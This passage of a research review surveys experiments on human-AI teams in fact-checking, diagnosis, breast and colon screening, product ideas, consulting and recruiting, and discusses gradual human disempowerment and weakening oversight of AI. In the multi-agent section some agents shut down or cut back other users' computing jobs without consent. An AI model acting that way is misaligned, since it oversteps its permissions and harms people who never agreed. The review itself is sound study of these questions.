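| All comparisons | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Comparisons with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Each bracketed range has a 95% probability of containing the true value, according to the meta-analysis's model. Across all comparisons, the evidence that feedback makes a difference is weak, because the data are only 2.4 times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. For comparisons with explanations, the ratio is 21, which is strong evidence, but the positive estimate is based on only 24 comparisons from four studies and its range still includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

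No study in the set tested feedback by giving it to only some participants, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked the characteristics recorded in the original meta-analysis one at a time, and the direction of the results did not change. They still describe their findings as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Their criticism of the typical experiment is well supported, but the claim that feedback would turn losses into gains is still a promising hypothesis.

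The fact-checking experiment suggests that feedback alone is not enough. Participants saw the correct answer after every statement, yet they kept overrating their own judgment, and their accuracy barely improved with practice. The AI gave them no explanations, so the result is consistent with Berger and colleagues' view that people need both feedback and explanations. Many real reviewers have neither, or learn the outcome too late to connect it with their decision.

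### A team that beat both parts at managing stock

A recent experiment gave people both feedback and the AI's reasoning. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants in a classroom played a game in which they ordered stock for a shop. Ordering too little lost sales, while excess stock cost money to store. Deliveries could arrive late or never.

A standard formula calculated an order from past demand. A language model could then adjust that order using the product's description, the date and recent events. Each participant was assigned three games based on real sales data, each with a different arrangement. The scores below are a standardized measure of profit.

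| Who decided | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model with the formula, guided by a person every four rounds | 0.464 |
| Person with the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model with the formula | 0.482 |
| Person with the model's recommendation and reasoning | 0.534 |

The best team scored about 10% higher than the better of its parts. Baek and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, and the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The person "alone" had the formula's recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show how an unaided person would have done.

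An average gain of this kind can arise even if no individual team does better than both its parts, because weak players might copy the model while strong players ignore it. To test this, Baek and colleagues took the scores of people playing without the model, raised any that were below the model's own score to that score, and compared the results with the team scores. If 80% of the adjusted scores are at or below some value but only 40% of the team scores are, at least 40% of people must have done better in a team than either they or the model would have done alone. The largest such gap in each of the three games implies that this was true of at least 60%, 30% and 36% of participants. The average benefit per person was clearly positive in only one game.

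People used the same kind of reasoning as the model but noticed different things. They changed its orders most after sudden jumps in demand. When deliveries went missing, the formula kept counting them as on their way, and the model sometimes did not detect this. People wrote off the missing stock and ordered more. They also cut orders for a blazer in summer and raised them as autumn approached. Their errors only partly overlapped with the model's, as the theory requires.

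Baek and colleagues' experiment differed from most of those in the meta-analysis in that participants made a series of connected decisions, saw actual demand after each one, and could compare the model's reasoning with what then happened. The researchers didn't vary these features separately, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

In the game, people who approved or changed every order did much better than those who gave the model general guidance every four rounds, and the guided model did no better than the model by itself. Baek and colleagues expect that better models or more frequent guidance could narrow this difference. The goal was always profit, so the game didn't test whether guidance would keep a model to a goal it might otherwise abandon.

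### Newer models

The 2024 meta-analysis covers experiments published through mid-2023, and most of the systems in it were not generative AI. Its results improved from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 for those published in the first half of 2023, and Vaccaro and colleagues saw possible signs of progress.

The newer evidence doesn't continue that trend. *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues' October 2026 study of experiments with generative AI, found a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of the person or the AI alone. The gain comes from 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers, but only 171 comparisons included the AI alone, so the loss is much less certain. Dividing the work was associated with better results on both measures. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, as would be expected if explanations mainly made people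 agree with the AI more.

*AutoAnalysis* used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. It covers only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so even this newer set probably contains few experiments with the latest models. As models improve, the AI will be stronger than the person on more tasks, and those are the tasks where the earlier teams lost most.

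Agarwal and colleagues estimated how their fact-checking teams would perform with a better model. They combined their 2024 measurements of people with new answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which scored 86.4% with web access. On a sample of 5,000 statements, the best team's predicted gain over the AI alone fell from 2.3 points with GPT-4o to 0.4 with Sol. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's probabilities, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than Sol's alone. These figures assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

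In the best arrangement with Sol, people would review only the 13.9% of statements on which the model's confidence was lowest. This maximizes accuracy when all errors are equally serious, but nobody would review the statements that Sol got wrong with high confidence.

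## Doctors diagnosing with AI

Hospitals can combine a doctor's judgment with an AI's by having the doctor read the AI's advice before deciding, by using a formula to pool diagnoses the two made separately, or by dividing the work between them. Researchers have tested all three, and the most accurate arrangement is not necessarily the one in which doctors catch the most errors.

### Doctors with a chatbot

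In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

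| Who answered | Median score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with their usual sources | 74% |
| Doctors who also had GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The two-point gain could easily be due to chance, so the trial did not clearly show that GPT-4 helped the doctors, and doctors with GPT-4 did far worse than GPT-4 alone. Every doctor whose transcript survived had used GPT-4, so a failure to use it does not explain these results.

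The 92% calls for some caution. It comes from three runs on the same six cases, using a prompt the researchers had refined, whereas 29 of the 50 doctors used chatbots less than once a month. Clinicians had already selected and summarized the facts of each case, which is a large part of diagnosis. The scoring also rewarded complete lists of evidence, which chatbots produce easily. Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors might have prompted the model badly or stuck to their first impressions, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that nobody tested either explanation in the trial.

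Later trials changed how the doctor and the model worked together. *From Tool to Teammate* used a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on the diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested suggestions that arrived while the doctor was still questioning a simulated patient. Its review of earlier work suggests that doctors benefit more if they have training in AI or if the model has a planned place in their work. It also reports a sign of overreliance.

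*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) tracked how doctors' diagnoses changed when an AI helped them. Doctors improved most on extremely rare diseases, where they had done worst alone, but they sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one from the AI.

Doctors do not always copy AI advice, however. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison does not show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

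### Sound and flawed suggestions

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that tested whether doctors would catch errors in AI suggestions. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult suggestions from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the suggestions unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

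| | Sound suggestions | Flawed suggestions in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages understate the harm, because doctors in the flawed group received sound suggestions for three of their six cases. If they did as well on those three as the other doctors did, they chose the correct diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with flawed suggestions.

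Even that figure does not measure how often doctors caught an error. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the correct answers probably came from doctors who never saw the wrong suggestion. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. It did not include untrained doctors either, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It may have, but doctors who took it still showed automation bias.

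A model that was wrong half the time would not stay in use long. At a realistic error rate, the average loss would be much smaller, but each error might be harder to catch, because a doctor who has found the model right in the last 50 cases has little reason to check the next one.

### Pooling separate diagnoses

A doctor who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's cannot be swayed by it. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, tested this approach. It used 40,762 diagnoses of 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosing. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnosed the same cases.

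Doctors and models could each give a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Software translated every entry into a standard medical code, so that different names for the same disease counted as one answer. It then gave each entry a score of w/r, where r is the entry's rank in its list and w is a weight based on how accurate the doctors or that model had been on other cases. Each model had its own weight, while all the doctors shared one. The software then added up the scores for each diagnosis to produce a single ranked list.

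Suppose two doctors and a model each have a weight of 1. One doctor ranks asthma first, the other ranks pneumonia first and the model ranks bronchitis first, but all three rank pulmonary embolism second. Asthma, pneumonia and bronchitis score 1 each. Pulmonary embolism scores ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5 and comes top, although none of them ranked it first. If all three had wrongly ranked asthma first, it would have scored 3, and pooling would have preserved the error.

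Errors cancel in this way when people and models make different ones. The coding system contains more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers can differ widely while correct ones match. Zöller and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another more than with doctors, especially when the models were wrong, so a doctor contributes something that another model would not.

Doctors complemented the models, since adding one doctor improved every model's results even though four of the five models did better than the average doctor. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from the model's list in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual doctor had listed it in 30% to 38% of those. Multiplied together, these figures mean that a doctor listed a correct diagnosis the model had missed in somewhere between 10% and 21% of all cases.

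The gain would probably be smaller in a clinic. The platform's editors may favour instructive cases over common, straightforward ones, and individual doctors missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of the cases studied. Zöller and colleagues therefore treat the improvement they measured as an upper bound. Two of them founded the platform and have a financial interest in it. The best model gained least from adding a doctor, which suggests that today's much stronger models would gain even less.

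People who answer separately can still make the same errors. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Majority votes raised this to 70.5%, but would have reached 75.6% if the participants' errors had been independent. Participants who had AI help while diagnosing shared fewer errors, so advice does not always make people's judgments more alike. But the experiment measured errors that people shared with each other, while a doctor's ability to catch an AI's error depends on the errors they share with the AI.

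### A second person to break ties

Pooling is harder when a question has only two possible answers, because everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. If one doctor and one AI disagree, a weighted vote goes with whichever has more weight. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a way around this called a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person decides without the AI's advice.

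Let each person be right with probability p and the AI with probability a, and suppose that their errors are independent. The tree gives the right answer if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person is too. Its accuracy is therefore

pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap = p² + 2p(1 − p)a.

If each person is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7) and the AI is right 80% of the time (a = 0.8), the tree is right 82.6% of the time, which is better than either alone. The tree beats a single person whenever the AI is better than chance. It beats the AI only if a is below p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), which is about 84% when people are right 70% of the time and 94% when they are right 80% of the time. Above that level, the two people too often outvote the AI when it is right.

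Berger and colleagues applied the tree to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. Four were medical, covering skin cancer and colonoscopy, and the rest included fake reviews and manipulated videos. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. It did not always beat the AI alone, but it narrowed the gap where people with advice had been less accurate than the AI. Among expert dermatologists, adding explanations to the advice did not improve accuracy, while the tree raised it by three percentage points.

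The tree has an advantage in this comparison because it can use two people. It needed the second person, the tiebreaker, in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Its results depended heavily on the tiebreaker's accuracy. When the first person came from the least accurate third of participants, the tree beat advice by 17 points with a tiebreaker from the most accurate third, but did about one point worse with a tiebreaker from the least accurate third. A hospital could therefore reserve its best diagnosticians for disputed cases. The study simulated this on a computer by pairing people's recorded answers, and no hospital tried it. A real tiebreaker who knew the case was in dispute might behave differently.

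### Dividing the work in breast screening

Unlike pooling, which adds work, dividing the work can save a lot of it. In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used an AI's risk score to decide whether a scan needed one reader or two. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with the AI or to the usual two readers.

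The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans expected at each score. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or above. The software hid these marks at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their reading. Radiologists decided which women to recall for further tests.

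*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results, which covered the cancers that screening had missed. Doctors diagnose these interval cancers between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
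| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with the AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial met its main aim of showing that the AI did not make them substantially more common.

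The interval rates correspond to about 82 cancers with the AI and 93 without it. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the other extra cancers found at screening may be ones that the next round would have found anyway, and some might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, the AI group had no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, but among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade. Results from the next screening round would help show how valuable the earlier detection is.

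MASAI cannot establish complementarity, because no group had its scans read by the AI alone. It does show that radiologists overruled the AI. The AI flagged 655 scans as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9%. If they had recalled every woman whose scan scored 10, the recall rate would have been at least 7.2% instead of 2.1%. The published figures do not include how many of the women they did not recall had cancer.

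The check on cancers that the AI misses is weaker. Radiologists could see the risk score while reading, and Hernström and colleagues intended the score to make them less suspicious of low-risk scans and more suspicious of high-risk ones. If the AI gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the scan instead of two, without marks from the AI and expecting to find nothing. The interval results suggest that this did no harm overall, but it could still do harm for particular kinds of cancer. Screening found fewer invasive lobular cancers in the AI group than in the control group, 31 against 40. That difference may be due to chance, and an earlier study did not find that the AI tends to give these cancers low scores.

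### Colonoscopy after routine AI use

A radiologist who reads the scan before turning on the AI's marks still practises finding cancers. In colonoscopy, by contrast, AI commonly highlights suspected growths on the screen during the examination, so doctors may come to rely on it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when the AI was off, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced the AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

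In the three months before the AI was introduced, these doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. This is a fall of six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male, and their reasons for having a colonoscopy differed somewhat. The association remained after adjusting for age and sex, but the study had no comparison group of similar doctors who went without AI over the same months, so other changes at the centres could also explain the fall. Detection of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Doctors found eight cancers in the later period and six in the earlier one,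 but these numbers are too small to support firm conclusions.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill. They may have kept the ability to spot adenomas but searched less carefully after getting used to AI prompts. The result for patients is the same either way, but practice might restore a lost skill, while a lapse in attention might call for a different routine on days without AI.

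Another study found no such decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes how Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years, across more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved even without the AI, and those who found few neither improved nor declined. The study included no beginners, and some of its authors had helped develop the AI system. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial published in 2026, still describes the evidence on long-term effects as scarce.

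If the Polish finding is right, trials may also overstate how much AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomized trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If the same doctors worked both with and without AI in some of those trials, part of the gain may have come from doctors searching less well without it.

### Accuracy and the AI's errors

Pooling has the best evidence of complementarity, but it can be a weaker check on the AI than advice. In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, people's own judgments conflicted with the AI's in about a third of cases. The AI was right in 21% of all cases and wrong in 13%. Applying their average results to 1,000 cases gives these numbers of correct final answers:

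| | Person sees the AI's advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong (210 cases) | 71 | 149 |
| AI wrong, first person right (130 cases) | 104 | 61 |
| All disagreements (340 cases) | 175 | 210 |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own answers, so they missed many correct suggestions but rejected 80% of the wrong ones. The tiebreaker rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers, because the cases the AI gets wrong often mislead people too. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right more often than it was wrong.

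That 80% seems hard to reconcile with the trial in Pakistan, where wrong suggestions did much more damage. This may be because Berger and colleagues counted cases in which people had already reached a correct answer, whereas the doctors in Pakistan could read the suggestion before forming a view. If so, asking doctors to record a diagnosis first would make them better at catching errors, though the trial did not test this.

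Which arrangement is better also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. By these figures, the tree produces 78 more correct answers than advice does where the AI was right, and 43 fewer where the AI was wrong. Advice would do less harm overall if letting through an AI error were more than 1.8 times as bad as failing to correct a doctor's error. That is conceivable if many hospitals use the same model and repeat its mistakes, while doctors' mistakes vary between hospitals.

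An effective check also needs someone who can change the outcome. In Zöller and colleagues' method, a formula produces the final list, and a doctor who notices the AI's error has only one weighted vote. A hospital could let a doctor review the pooled list and overrule it, but the list would then be advice to that doctor, who might be reluctant to reject it because other doctors helped produce it.

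## Field experiments in companies

Hospital trials compare ways of making one diagnosis at a time, but a company has to combine the work of many people. Giving each of them an AI could make the company more capable, or it could just produce more material for someone to sort through. Bostrom also lists organizations among the paths to intelligence beyond the human level. However, the best-known field experiments measured one person or a pair working for a day or less.

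### One person with AI and two people without

Between May and July 2024, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble held one-day online workshops in which staff developed product ideas for their own business units. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reported on 776 professionals. The journal version also includes 15 people who finished the workshop without completing the surveys, for a total of 791.

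The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one research and development specialist and one commercial specialist. Expert graders scored every proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

| | One person | Pair | One person with AI | Pair with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality compared with one person alone | – | +6.3% | +9.6% | +10.2% |
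| Share of proposals in the top tenth | 5.8% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 15.0% |
| Average length in words | 381 | 412 | 886 | 925 |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. AI helped pairs less than it helped individuals, and the difference between pairs with and without it could be due to chance (p = 0.24). Graders don't seem to have rewarded length, since longer proposals by people without AI scored no better than shorter ones.

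AI also narrowed the gap between specialists. Among people working alone without it, researchers leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards commercial ones, but the two groups' proposals were about equally technical when they used AI. Among people who rarely developed products, those with AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on quality than those working alone without it. Pairing such people with each other, without AI, raised quality by only 0.02 standard deviations.

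Whether this makes the company more capable depends on how it uses its staff. Pairs with AI produced the most top proposals per attempt, but 100 employees form only 50 pairs. At the rates in the table, those pairs would produce 7.5 top proposals, while 100 individuals with AI would produce 7.7. The company could therefore have twice as many proposals of similar quality, or the same number from half the staff.

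A company that used AI to get more proposals would still need somebody to pick out the good ones, and AI did not help with that. Everyone in the experiment had to write five ideas and develop one. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI and 20% for a random choice. The ideas that people with AI chose were still better on average, because they had better ideas to choose from. The researchers suggest that AI may flatter its users' ideas, or that people judge an idea less well when they did not fully develop it themselves. They conclude that human judgment is still valuable for choosing ideas, but they did not test how well an AI would have chosen.

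### The consulting task that GPT-4 got wrong

An earlier experiment shows how much such averages depend on the task. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports this 2023 study of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of them did 18 small tasks in designing and marketing a shoe. GPT-4 raised the quality of their answers by an average of 32% and their speed by about 25%, and it helped the weaker consultants most.

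The researchers gave the other half a task designed so that GPT-4 would fail without considerable human guidance. The consultants had to advise a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most growth potential. A spreadsheet appeared to contain everything they needed, but interview notes contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting. The introduction didn't prevent the drop in accuracy, though the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

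Graders who did not know the right answer also scored each recommendation for how clear, coherent and persuasive it was. By the study's estimates, wrong recommendations written with AI scored about 7 out of 10, while right ones written without it scored about 6. A manager who judged reports by the quality of their argument would have preferred the wrong ones written with AI to the right ones written without it.

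GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models may well solve the brand problem. The researchers also used only one such task and chose it for its difficulty, so the result can't show how often consultants encounter such tasks. Recognizing them is still a problem, though. The consultants were working in their own field on a familiar kind of case, and many still did not notice that the task was beyond the AI's ability.

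### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people check an AI less as it improves, a better AI could lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out a simple model of this. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a reviewer. Checking a case properly always reveals the right answer, but the effort subtracts 0.2, so checking yields 0.8. A reviewer whose AI is right 75% of the time will check every case and make no mistakes. If the AI improves to 85%, following it without checking yields 0.85, so the reviewer stops checking and gets 15% of cases wrong.

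To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters. Each decided which of 44 applicants for a software job to interview, based only on their mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters worked either without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and those with an AI were told its accuracy. They practised on the first 12 applications. The results cover the other 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

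| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| AI errors caught, per 100 applications | – | 24 of 25 | 8 of 15 | – |
| Right recommendations overturned, per 100 applications | – | 23 of 75 | 18 of 85 | 15 of 100 |

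The last two rows follow from the others. A recruiter can be right by following a correct recommendation or by rejecting a wrong one, so the number of errors caught is half of (correct decisions − recommendations followed + AI errors). For the 85% AI, that is (74.4 − 73.9 + 15) / 2, or about 8. These figures are rough because each AI's accuracy is approximate.

Recruiters seem to have been a much better check on the weaker AI. They caught nearly all of its errors, but only about half of the better AI's. However, they also overturned more of the weaker AI's correct recommendations, which is why the two groups ended up with almost the same accuracy.

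Dell'Acqua concludes from thin evidence that recruiters with the weaker AI made better decisions than those with the better AI. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). A second measure, which also counted how confident recruiters were, favoured the weaker AI by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale, at the edge of statistical significance. It is much clearer that the weaker AI made recruiters work harder, since they spent longer on each application. But recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with none, so the better AI did not clearly reduce their effort. Dell'Acqua's model also treats effort as always leading to the right answer, although unaided recruiters were right only 72% of the time.

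Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson from the same numbers. The better AI would have scored 85% alone, and the recruiters lowered that to 74%, so Collins would remove them from simple prediction tasks like this one. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions described the two AIs with slightly different wording as well as different percentages, so nobody can tell which of these the recruiters were responding to.

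Collins is right if accuracy is all that matters. The recruiters overturned about 18 correct recommendations from the 85% accurate AI while catching 8 of its errors. Keeping them as a check would therefore make sense only if an AI error did more than about 2.4 times the harm of overturning a correct recommendation. That could be true of some decisions, but nothing in the experiment suggests it was true of this one.

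### An AI interviewer

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants at a recruitment firm to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview, along with a standardized test, and decided whom to hire. AI-led interviews resulted in 12% more job offers, contrary to professional recruiters' forecasts.

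This experiment compares a person with an AI at one step of the work, while people keep the final decision. It has no group in which AI handled the whole process. The Procter & Gamble and consulting experiments had no AI-only group either, so they can show that people do better with AI than without it (augmentation), but not that the team outperforms both people and AI working alone (complementarity). In the recruiter experiment, the teams' results can be compared with the AI's own accuracy. Teams with the better AI did worse than that AI alone, and teams with the weaker AI did about as well as that AI alone.

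### Agents that each serve one person

As more employees delegate work to AI agents, a company's performance will also depend on how those agents treat one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this with simulated users whose agents had to share a scarce resource. It compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The results below are for Claude Opus 5, one of five models tested, in teams whose agents could message each other.

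| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | A separate agent for each user |
|---|---|---|
| A computing budget (share of the best possible value) | 64% | 30% |
| A deadline for software changes (share of the best possible value) | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar, with patients' details spread over several calls (share of urgent cases handled successfully) | 85% | 70% |

In a fourth setting, where users shared a food order or a booking, the single agent met a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams.

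Some of the failures look like diffusion of responsibility. When the number of users sharing a computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams failed to book some urgent patients, and in 80% of those cases at least one agent had all the facts that made the case urgent.

In the computing task, the OpenAI and Qwen models shut down or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually had higher total scores, so a better result for the group can come with harm to people who never agreed to it.

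Paliskara and colleagues also found that adding an agent to lead the team improved results in the computing-budget setting. In the clinic, stricter instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Separate agents therefore need not do worse than a single agent, but the remedies differed between settings, and the researchers already knew which jobs and patients should come first. In a real company, people with competing interests would have to decide that.

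### Gradual disempowerment

Each simulated user could have approved of everything their own agent did and still been worse off. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that something similar could happen to whole societies. They call an economy or a state aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, and argue that two things keep it aligned. One is deliberate control, such as voting, striking or refusing to buy a product. The other is its dependence on human labour and cooperation. They consider this dependence easy to overlook because every society has had it.

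People can buy coffee because others need their work and pay for it. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and people spend much of that money on things they want. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has a reason to educate them and avoid provoking them. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government funded by oil revenue instead of taxes can be less responsive to its citizens.

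AI could remove companies' and governments' dependence on people through a series of reasonable decisions. A company replaces some of its staff with AI because its competitors have done so, and reduces human supervision because checking slows the work. A government automates its offices to save money. People then get a smaller share of their income from wages, and the state gets a smaller share of its revenue from taxing wages, so companies and governments lose less by neglecting people. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation.

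Workers can lose bargaining power without any AI disobeying anyone or seeking power. A manager who approves an AI system can check that it does its job, and the check may be entirely effective. But the loss comes from thousands of such approvals together, and no single manager decides on it. Human review of each system therefore can't guarantee that the whole remains aligned.

### Owners, voters and loyal AI

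One objection is that people would still own the companies. Kulveit and colleagues accept that owners might stay rich and that governments might share the wealth, but expect people's influence over the economy to shrink as AI systems make more of the decisions. This answer is incomplete, because if owners can still direct their AI systems, people still control the economy, although far fewer of them do. That would be a dangerous concentration of power, but humanity as a whole would be disempowered only if owners lost control too. Kulveit and colleagues argue that owners may lose control, because AI labour will be too fast, large and complex for people to supervise. Their argument therefore depends heavily on human oversight failing, even though it doesn't require any AI to rebel.

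Voters and laws would also remain. But according to the paper, politicians may come to rely on AI to write laws and even to find out what the law is, while a state that no longer needs its citizens' work has less to lose by ignoring them. Redistributing AI profits through the state would make people dependent on the state just as it stopped needing their work. Oil revenue is a fair comparison, but it does not always lead states to ignore their citizens. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can evidently survive when a state depends somewhat less on its citizens economically, though Norway still needs its people's labour.

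A third objection is that aligned AI could represent people, for example by giving everyone a capable agent to bargain for them and monitor officials. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each AI system can do what its instructions require while the society around it drifts away from what people want. *Worse Together* gives a small example of loyal agents producing a poor result for the group, and shows that agents can do much better once somebody gives them a common rule. Aligned AI might help a society agree on such rules, but people would need to start using it that way while they still had enough power to enforce them.

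*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share. If progress stopped while companies still needed people for much of their work, some of the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would remain.

### What the experiments can test

The company experiments support the early steps of the argument. At Procter & Gamble, AI raised quality by 0.37 standard deviations for individuals but only about 0.15 for pairs. The researchers take this as a rough indication that about 60% of the individuals' gain came from AI doing what a colleague would otherwise have done. The recruiter experiment shows why a company might drop human review. With the better AI, dropping it would have raised accuracy by about ten percentage points and saved the recruiters' wages.

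The later steps concern people's income and influence afterwards, which a one-day experiment cannot measure. Procter & Gamble chose the business problems, people judged the proposals, and the experiment did not replace anyone's job. An AI that helped the company pursue its existing goals would have scored well even if those goals stopped serving the company's staff and customers.

Testing the rest of the argument would take years of data on companies and countries. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Researchers could then see whether wages, public services and political rights decline where those figures rise fastest. They would have to separate the effect of replacing labour from other differences between countries. If the argument is right, waiting for clear results could also leave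 people with less power to act on them.

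## Engineers supervising AI agents

Most of the company experiments lasted a day or less, but software engineers supervise AI agents as part of their daily work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through Anthropic's public interface for developers. Much of the evidence on how people supervise agents therefore comes from programming.

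### From a request to finished code

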